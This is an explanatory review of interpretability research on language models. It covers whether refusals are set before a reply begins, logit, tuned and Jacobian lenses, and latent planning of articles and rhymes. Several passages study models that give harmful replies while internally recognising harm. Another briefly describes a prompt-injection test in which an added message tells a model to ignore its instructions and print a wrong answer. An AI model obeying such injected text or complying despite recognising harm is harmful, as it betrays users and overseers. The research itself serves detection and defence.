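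In these cases, the first sentence was sampled at random from the model's distribution. Until then the model could have either refused or complied, and it went on to write what usually follows such a sentence, much as Qi's base models did after an apology. Yang and colleagues found that a single token can have a similar effect. When they made the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B start with a safety-related word such as "Safety", harmful replies on one test fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. Replacing the first token of the reasoning can therefore change the outcome, even though that token usually varies too little to predict it.

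### What the later hidden states show

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that signs of safety training persist deep into a reply, even if the training mostly affects the first few tokens. They interrupted harmful and harmless replies every 25 tokens, up to 500, and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could use the hidden state at the marker to tell whether the reply was harmful, with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several families. It performed much worse on the hidden state at the last written word. In further tests, the signal at the marker was still readable 2,500 tokens into a harmful reply.

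The finding qualifies the view that safety training is shallow, because a model may still have the information that its reply is harmful even when its next-token probabilities give no sign that it will stop. But the signal concerns the harmfulness of the text so far, and isn't evidence that an early decision to refuse has persisted in the model. The inserted marker is also new input to the model. In training, it appears where replies, and therefore refusals, begin, and when Zhang and colleagues let well-trained models continue from it, the models usually refused. That looks like a disposition to refuse that depends on being at the start of a turn.

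A model can also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used a program to translate Gemma-3-27B's hidden states into short English descriptions as the model read and answered medical requests. The model refused 14 harmful requests, and for 11 of them, concern about safety appeared in the descriptions while it was still reading. The same concern appeared for the six harmful requests that the model fulfilled, but for none of 20 harmless requests. An explicit leaning towards refusal appeared during reading for only five of the 14 refused requests, and during the answer for all 14.

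Hauke and colleagues infer that the model commits to refusing only once it starts writing. Twenty harmful requests to one model are limited evidence, and the hidden states during the answer come from positions where the refusal may already be written. Howard's classifier also predicted refusals almost perfectly from the end of the prompt. Unlike the classifier, the translation program was not trained on examples of refusals, so it could easily miss a signal that a classifier can find. The finding that six requests raised a concern and still got an answer is more secure.

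The same distinction matters for interpreting *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, by Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025). They trained a probe to output a "refusal score" and applied it throughout the reasoning of models with good and bad safety records. In models with bad records, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning, then collapsed at the last few tokens before the answer. It dropped little or not at all in models with good records. Yin and colleagues describe the collapse as the suppression of an intention to refuse, and they found a small set of attention heads (separate units within the attention step of a layer) that lowered the score. Disabling 3% of such heads reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10%.

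That intervention is good evidence that the late drop helps to cause the harmful replies, but weaker evidence that the high score before the drop was an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to detect harmful subject matter. If so, a model that recognises a dangerous topic throughout its reasoning but never leans towards refusing would also get a high score.

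A language model may have a refusal word among its leading candidates and still not refuse. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a reply over many steps instead of from left to right. Signs of a refusal appeared at some step in 96% to 98% of the unsafe answers, but the model settled on a refusal word in only 2% to 4% of them.

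### Decided, or only predictable?

Being able to predict a refusal from the first hidden state doesn't show that the model has already decided to refuse. A teacher can predict that a pupil who works out 17 × 23 carefully will get 391, but the pupil doesn't have the answer before starting. Similarly, identical outcomes over many samples don't show that the decision came before the reasoning because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out about their own measure, a model might decide during the reasoning and still reach the same outcome each time.

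Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the three-hundredth word as fully as the first, but nobody would say the model had decided on that word before it started writing. Howard's AUROC of 0.99 shows more specifically that a simple classifier can predict from the hidden state whether the model will refuse, without running the rest of the computation.

Even this may reveal more about the requests than about the model. Someone who had never used a chatbot could guess many of the refusals from the prompts alone, and a probe could make the same guesses from any hidden state that represents the prompt well. Ri and colleagues reduced this problem by testing harmful and harmless prompts separately, but some harmful requests are more blatant than others. Their control used the identity of the first thinking token, not the wording of the prompt. A stricter control would try to predict one model's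 refusals from another model's hidden states. If that worked equally well, the probe would be detecting a property of the request that any competent reader could recognise.

A more direct test is to change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues added a vector associated with refusal at the first generated token of two reasoning models. Harmful replies fell from 49.2% to 15.0% in one and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the other. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on whether a model calls an outside tool, such as a search engine. A probe could often predict the choice before the model had written its reasoning, in some cases before it had written any. Shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the choice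 changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one.

These experiments show that such directions can influence what a model does. They don't prove that the model normally uses them in the same way, since a strong enough push might work through a mechanism it seldom uses. Where the push reversed only 7% of the choices, most of what determined the choices must have been elsewhere or too firmly fixed for the push to change.

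For clear-cut requests, the evidence suggests that the model is already disposed to refuse by the end of the prompt, and that this disposition contributes to the refusal. To count as an intention, the disposition would also have to keep guiding the reply when its wording drifts. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave borderline requests to the distilled Llama model, one randomly drawn sentence often determined whether it refused, so it makes little sense to say that the model had decided before that sentence was drawn.

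## Do the middle layers show what the model was about to say?

A classifier trained to spot refusals detects only refusals. Two more general methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, turn the hidden state of any layer into a full next-token distribution, so researchers can list the leading candidates after layer 10, layer 20 and so on up to the final output. Sometimes one word leads in the middle layers and a different word leads in the final output. This can look as if the model was about to say the first word and then held it back. If that is what happened, the middle layers would reveal an intention that doesn't show in the final probabilities.

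### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Howard and colleagues used to look for "sorry" in Qwen2.5, dates from 2020, when its inventor tried it on GPT-2. It relies on the way each layer passes on its results. A layer computes an update from the hidden state it receives and adds that update to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that layer $\ell$ receives and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the update. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the hidden state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the matrix that produces the logits, called the unembedding matrix $W_U$. In terms of the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the final logits are

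$$\text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big]\,W_U$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

After softmax, this gives the distribution the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing or, as *U-Space* (2026) describes it, were the identity function.

Training doesn't require a middle layer's hidden state to be readable through the unembedding matrix. The lens often works anyway because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it (a residual connection). If part of the hidden state raises the score for "Canberra" at layer 20, it will usually still do so at the final layer unless a later layer cancels it.

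Suppose, in an invented example, that "Sydney" and "Canberra" are the only candidates and we can ignore layer normalisation. At layer 20 the lens gives logits of 3 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Canberra", so "Sydney" has a probability of .73. The remaining layers add 0.5 to "Sydney" and 3 to "Canberra". The final logits are therefore 3.5 and 5, which give "Canberra" a probability of .82.

In GPT-2, the distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens failed on several later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible next word.

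The lens also systematically favoured some tokens over others. If a lens is unbiased, each token's average probability over a large sample of text should be the same at a middle layer as in the final output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of a model with 160 million parameters and one about 75 times as large differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore have the highest probability at a middle layer only because the lens raises its probability there whatever the text.

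### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to correct each layer's hidden state before applying the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average. The matrix $A_\ell$ translates between the ways layer $\ell$ and the final layer encode information, which can differ considerably. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the model, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. This took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

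The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and gave sensible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. It also had lower perplexity on every model family tested. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) A lens trained on the base model LLaMA-13B worked almost as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from it, which suggests that Vicuna's post-training had little effect on the representations the lens uses.

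A trained lens might exploit features that predict the model's output without influencing it. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens. They replaced the hidden state's value along one direction at a time with its average and measured how much the lens's distribution changed. Then they made the same replacement inside the model and measured the change in its output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

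*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* replaced the ten most important directions in Pythia-160M with values from an unrelated text and checked whether the same tokens gained and lost probability in the lens and in the final output. The changes matched better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests show that the tuned lens relies on features the model uses. But the results are averages over many texts, so they can't show whether a particular word at the top of the list in layer 15 influenced what the model wrote.

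### Agreement that training builds in

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so we should expect its predictions to resemble that output. Suppose the hidden state at layer 10 represents the question "What is the capital of Australia?" but contains nothing about the answer. If the training text included enough questions of this kind, the lens could learn to turn that hidden state into a high probability for "Canberra". The lens would then show the answer several layers before the model had computed it.

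*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reports that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that required unspoken intermediate steps. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, explains that this happens because the tuned lens estimates what the final layer will probably contain. If a model is processing something about basketball, the estimate includes associations that later layers have yet to compute.

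Anthropic's alternative is the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change in a middle layer's hidden state would affect the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix $J_\ell$, and the lens is

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}[J_\ell h_\ell])$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. If a word ranks high in the Jacobian lens, the hidden state tends to make it more likely at some point, though not necessarily as the next word. In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes such words as things Claude could talk about if asked.

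Agreement between the tuned lens and the output at an early layer still shows that a simple map can recover the output from that layer. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that lenses measure how accessible a prediction is and don't identify which layers compute it.

What a lens shows also depends on what it was trained to match. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares the usual tuned lens with one trained to match the true probabilities, and reports that the model's prediction was closest to the true probabilities at early-to-middle layers. A researcher who looked only for agreement with the final output could miss this. But a lens trained on the true probabilities might learn things the model doesn't use, which is why Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on the model's output.

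### A word that leads and then loses

Lincroft and colleagues report that a participant at the workshop for philosophy students looked for gender stereotypes in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B by entering the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The logit lens ranked "steward" high in several layers, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

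This sequence of words has more than one possible explanation. One is that the model was about to give a stereotyped answer and then suppressed it, since "steward" could be the beginning of "stewardess".

"Steward" might be an intermediate step. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, uses the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" To reach "eight", a model would have to identify the spider first. If a lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, we wouldn't conclude that the model had intended to answer "spider". Similarly, the model may have retrieved several jobs associated with aircraft, including "steward", before selecting one.

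*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a more extreme example. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In the final layers, the lens switched to "edly", the rest of the word. "Seven" was the result of a side task, so its disappearance doesn't mean the model had considered writing "seven" and changed course.

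Alternatively, the lens might be misleading. For example, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites a finding that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language. A model writing in French might show "flower" in the middle layers and "fleur" at the end. The model may really represent the concept in a form close to the English word. But according to the review of Anthropic's paper, English tokens may have slightly longer vectors in the unembedding matrix, which would give them more extreme logits and put them at the top of the list more often.

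The logit lens doesn't always mislead in this way. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used it to check whether models favoured the correct answer at each step of their written reasoning. The logit lens's results matched those of a tuned lens in at least 99.2% of cases. At middle layers, they also matched the results of Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put its content into words, on 75.6% of steps. On the remaining steps, only Patchscopes found the correct answer. In these tests, the logit lens sometimes missed the correct answer but almost never detected it falsely.

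A third possibility is that later layers corrected a poor guess, as they do with "Sydney" in the invented example. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers the model needed before its leading candidate stopped changing. It needed more layers for questions it had taken longer to learn during training, as we would expect if later layers improve on rough guesses in difficult cases.

Later layers can also make an answer worse. Halawi and colleagues showed models several worked examples with wrong answers before asking a new question, and found that the early layers were often less affected by the bad examples than the final layers were. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the final layer.

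This result fits the continuation-statistics reading without any suppressed intention, although it looks as though the model had the right answer and held it back. These were base models, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. So the later layers improved the prediction, even though they made the answer false.

### Do models suppress the right answer?

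Letter counting may come closest to a real case of suppression. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet in most layers, a probe recovered the correct count from the hidden state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time.

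They then applied the logit lens to prompts that the models got wrong. In the last layers, the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one grew. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. They concluded that the models often compute the correct count and that a few components in the last layers suppress it.

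The growing gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompts were selected because the model answered them incorrectly, so the gap had to be positive at the top layer. The gap would also grow if the distribution just became sharper. Suppose that at a middle layer "1" has a probability of .02 and the correct answer, "3", has .01, and that at the top layer they have .60 and .30. The gap grows from .01 to .30, but "1" is always twice as likely as "3", so no layer suppresses "3" relative to "1".

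Datta and colleagues also have some causal evidence from activation patching, in which they copied the output of individual components from a run with one word into a run with a different word. Patching one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer reduced the model's preference for the first word's count, though a head that supported the correct answer would have increased it. That head does seem to work against the correct answer.

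But the model may never have settled on the correct count. A strong tendency to answer "1" could have outweighed weak information about that count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was also less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, than at the end of the word, so some of the information may never have reached the last token.

### Interventions that could decide

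Changing the middle layers and watching the output can separate these explanations. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it. The Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component of the hidden states with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

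The same method could be used on "steward". If removing that component didn't change the output, the word would be either an artefact of the lens or something the model represented but didn't use. If it were an intermediate step, replacing it should change the answer in a predictable way, as replacing "spider" with "ant" should change "eight" to "six".

The review describes a result of this kind for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model has to get from champagne to France and then to Paris. For questions like this, swapping the intermediate concept (here, France) in the middle layers changed the output more often than swapping the answer. This makes sense if the model hasn't computed the answer yet. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

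A value can also remain readable after it stops mattering. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model to multiply two numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by a third number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 22 and the answer is 39. Before answering, the model passes through six hidden "thought" positions where it writes nothing. The logit lens gave the intermediate value an average probability of .36 to .71 across these positions.

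Liang and Pan then changed the second number and copied in hidden states from the original run. Copying them in just before the first thought position could restore the original answer every time. At the first thought position this worked about 80% of the time, and at the second it worked about 70% of the time in the earlier layers. From the third position on, it never restored the original answer, although the lens could still decode the intermediate value there.

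Correction is harder to distinguish from suppression, because disabling the layers that lower the probability of "steward" would make the word more likely in both cases. We would also need to vary the question. Layers that correct a poor guess should not lower the probability of "steward" when it is a good answer, for instance after "king: queen, actor: actress, air steward:". If they lowered it there too, they would be suppressing the word itself.

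Even then, we would only have evidence of a suppressed word. An intention to answer "stewardess" would also have to shape what comes after "co", so removing the internal state behind that intention should change the later sentences even if the next token stays the same. Few existing methods can test this. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, most current methods for tracing a computation explain a single token, and behaviour over many tokens remains difficult to analyse.

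### What else the logits contain

Forecasting the next token requires only a small part of the hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained lenses for eight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Lenses restricted to 3–6% of the hidden state's dimensions forecast the output as well as unrestricted ones. The rest of the hidden state can hold information that has little to do with the next word, and some of that information reaches the final logits.

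Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." They then trained probes to recover facts about the picture from the hidden states, the final logits, or the tuned-lens logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

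| Information given to the probe | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Several dozen top final logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| The same, with only 20 visible | 45% | 66% | 1.58 |
| Final "yes" and "no" only | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

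The second and third rows use the same number of values, because the researchers took two final logits for each layer of the model. The final logits contained about as much information about the object as the readings from inside the model, and only somewhat less about the rest of the picture. Some of the colour information may have come from the question, which often named the colour. But the probes could also recover colours, sizes and materials that the question hadn't mentioned.

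When a model answers "Yes" to the question about the blue sphere, its final logits may therefore reveal that the sphere is large and made of metal, even though the model isn't about to say so. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that these extra details didn't in practice change the probability of answering "yes" or "no". The less likely tokens in a distribution are thus a poor guide to what else the model considered saying, because their logits partly reflect whatever the model has represented about its input.

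In the same study, the probability of "Yes" for photographs of everyday scenes fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers. When the researchers blurred the pictures or added noise, the final answer shifted towards "No", but the middle layers often still favoured "Yes". The leading answer also switched more often between layers, and the researchers suggest that noise seems to "prolong internal deliberation".

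That description may be too strong. A drop in the probability of "yes" from .51 at one layer to .49 at the next counts as a switch, although almost nothing has changed. The researchers had also trained their lenses on ordinary text, so some of the fluctuation on questions about pictures may have come from the lenses. And if the evidence for an object is faint, it may be reasonable for later layers to reverse an early prediction that the object is there.

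### Using trajectories in practice

Researchers can use these trajectories without deciding what they mean. *TRACE* (2026) uses the logit lens to track each candidate answer's score through the layers, then uses the pattern to correct the model's final choice. This correction could help whether the later layers had suppressed a right answer or only replaced a good guess with a worse one.

Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens trajectories to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They gave Pythia-12B multiple-choice questions with an added message telling it to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. On five of the nine tests, the trajectories separated altered prompts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.98 or higher. But a simpler detector, which checked whether the hidden state at one middle layer was unusual, did just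 as well on most of the tests and clearly worse on only one.

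## Does the model already know the words that come later?

The English articles "a" and "an" provide a small test of whether a model has information about later words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the noun will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The model has to write the article before the noun, so if it usually gets the article right, the distribution at that position must contain some information about the noun.

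Suppose a model ends this sentence with "accountant" 60% of the time, "auditor" 10% and "bookkeeper" 30%, always with the correct article. The probability of "an" is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

The .7 gives only a little information about the coming noun, since it would be the same if "auditor" were the likely noun and "accountant" the unlikely one. It also doesn't prove that the model represents any noun when it computes the article, because the model might only have learned that "an" is common after phrases like this one. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at the hidden states and change them.

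### A strict definition of a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and that representation meets two conditions. It must cause the model to write that word somewhere beyond the next token, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

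A representation of a later word is a plan only if it also affects the words leading up to it. For example, a representation of "accountant" is a plan if it leads the model to write both "an" and "accountant". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But this isn't a plan, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

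Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The correct article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. When "a" was correct, every model wrote it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a", even when "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with size among the middle models, and the 14-billion-parameter model got it right more than 80% of the time.

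The small models failed despite having the necessary knowledge. In a similar task, the prompt described some animals, took a few away and asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "Now, there". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out that one dog was left by the time they had to write the number, but this didn't influence the earlier verb.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans using transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down part of a layer's computation into many components called features. Few features are active on any given text, and each tends to respond to a single concept. The researchers often found that features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were already active at the word "is", before the article. Switching these features off made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Making the features five times as strong made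 the models much more likely to write "an" in cases they had got wrong. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the noun only to produce "an". Features for the noun worked largely through other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen froze those intermediate features, the noun features had much less effect.

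A model could produce "an accountant" without planning if it had stored the whole phrase. Hanna and Ameisen answer this objection by pointing out that the models used similar features to choose "is" in "there is 1 dog left", which is less likely to be a stored phrase. The ability is inconsistent, however. On Spanish nouns, no model correctly chose the feminine article "la" more than about 60% of the time, and few features for the coming noun were active.

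Their checks also show how easily a planned word can change. When they supplied the wrong verb, the two largest models they tested, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, often changed the number to fit. After "is", these models tended to write "1" even if several animals were left, which made the sentence grammatical but false. A speaker who intended to report the right number would more likely have accepted the bad grammar.

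### From the noun's sound to the article

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, traced the choice between "a" and "an" in more detail in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The choice depends on the sound of the next word, not its spelling ("an hour", "a university"), yet these models were trained only on text. Kim and Lee trained a classifier on the vectors for regular words such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly across the three models, using a single direction in the vector space.

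Kim and Lee then adapted Future Lens, a method that Pal and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test whether one hidden state anticipates tokens beyond the next one. They trained a map from the hidden state just before the article to the final hidden state at the article, from which the model predicts the following word. In the late layers, the map's top five candidates included the word that followed the article in up to about 90% of cases, far more often than for randomly chosen positions. They kept only examples where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the word after it, so the 90% applies to words that were easy to predict.

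The map also let Kim and Lee carry the sound direction back to the position before the article. They shifted the hidden state along this direction to make a forecast of a word like "banana" resemble a forecast of a word like "apple" in this one respect. At the most responsive layers, the shift reversed the preferred article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases, so the sound of the expected word influences the article. They measured the change in the article but not in the word after it, so their experiment is better evidence for backward planning than for forward planning.

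Steering worked in a model with 1 billion parameters, although the smallest Qwen3 models never wrote "an". These results are compatible because Kim and Lee selected cases for the steering test in which the model already preferred either "an" or "a". The test therefore shows how a small model chooses "an" when it does, but not how often it does.

### Planning a rhyme

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the very next word. A rhyme leaves more room for planning, because the first line of a couplet fixes the sound of a word that may be eight or ten tokens away. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

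*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts what Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model would end the line with it. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a few examples from one closed model.

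Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, called steering, needs no transcoders. To move a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed the vector

$$v = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ing}}\right)$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state at the end of first lines with that rhyme. They added $v$ to the hidden state at one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and then let the model write. In one case, Gemma2 9B would have followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

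Steering at the last word made nearly all the models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To check whether the earlier words of the second line had prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then asked the model to supply that word again. With only "And stood for years, enduring every" as the prompt, nothing indicates that the next word should rhyme with "brick". If the model still writes "trick", the earlier words in the line must have led towards it.

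All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the same rate. The experiment also worked on questions with one-word answers, where steering at the question mark from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart" changed the balance of "an" and "a" in every model.

These results show that something at the end of the first line influences the whole second line, but it need not be a plan. Adding the vector to the last word of the first line may just make the model treat that line as if it had ended in a different word. Similarly, if someone replaced "wing" with "flight" at the end of a poet's first line, the poet would choose a different rhyme, even if they had not yet thought about the second line.

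The line break is a more informative place to intervene because it has no sound of its own. If changing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position and used it later. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) measured separately what information the line break contains and what the model uses. They studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes on the hidden state at the line break predicted the rhyme word, on average eight tokens ahead, far better than probes on ordinary text predicted a word at that distance. The probes on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, probe accuracy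 was clearly higher at the line break than at the next position.

They then used activation patching. For example, they replaced hidden states from a line ending in "fright" with those from the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line ended with the inserted rhyme when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
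|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In three of these four models, the line break had almost no influence on the rhyme, although probes could read the rhyme there in the two large ones. Those models kept drawing on the word "fright" itself while writing the second line. Ma and Rui suggest that if attention at the line break draws heavily on the rhyme word, the hidden state there will contain information about the rhyme whether or not any later computation uses it.

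In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, changing the rhyme word had a strong effect up to about layer 30. That effect then fell sharply as the effect of changing the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 67% and 2% is far too large for the small sample to explain.

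Their patching test covers only the rhyme at the end. Maar and colleagues also examined the words leading up to the rhyme in the same model, Gemma3 27B. When they steered it at the line break, the words in the second lines set up the new rhyme about as well as when they steered at the last word. Of the open models, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B come closest to what Lindsey and colleagues described in Haiku.

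### Rhyming without a plan

A model can also produce a good rhyme by improvising. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features early in the line that pointed to "habit" and that, if suppressed, would change the words leading up to it. They found none. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final word, where the model seems to have combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab it".

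Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar process in Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line, but features that respond near the end of a line of verse later became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, which made its sound available for choosing the last word. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme didn't make it any more likely.

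That last finding seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results, which showed evidence of preparation in all 23 models they tested, including Qwen3, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place when they asked for the final word, so the model could find the rhyme even if the second line didn't lead up to it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to wording in the second line that only slightly favors the rhyme.

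The studies also differ in what they count as the planned item. Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular word, such as "habit", while Maar and colleagues mostly looked for a family of rhymes. A model could plan to rhyme without planning to write "habit" if it kept track of a sound throughout the line, chose words that suit it and settled on "habit" only at the end.

A model that improvises a rhyme may still plan other text. Nainani and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems, where it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. One problem required sorting a list of pairs by the second element, which Python numbers as 1. When the model wrote a comma after the list's name, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, omitting the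 sorting instruction, and the program failed its tests.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might be learned late and piecemeal. If the model wrongly predicts "a" in pretraining, the existing text still supplies "an", and the model can predict "accountant" from there, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. It does have to when reward training uses replies the model wrote itself, which may encourage planning. Together with the improvement they found from small Qwen3 models to larger ones, this gives some reason to expect more planning in current assistants than in the models tested here.

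### How far ahead can researchers read?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how quickly information about later tokens fades. They trained small models on sentences from an artificial grammar and compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes. They then compared the code $A$ for all the hidden states before the continuation with the code $B$ for the final hidden state at each later position. The mutual information between them is

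$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This measure is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. Ten tokens into the continuation, the measure had fallen to about a fifth of its value for the first token.

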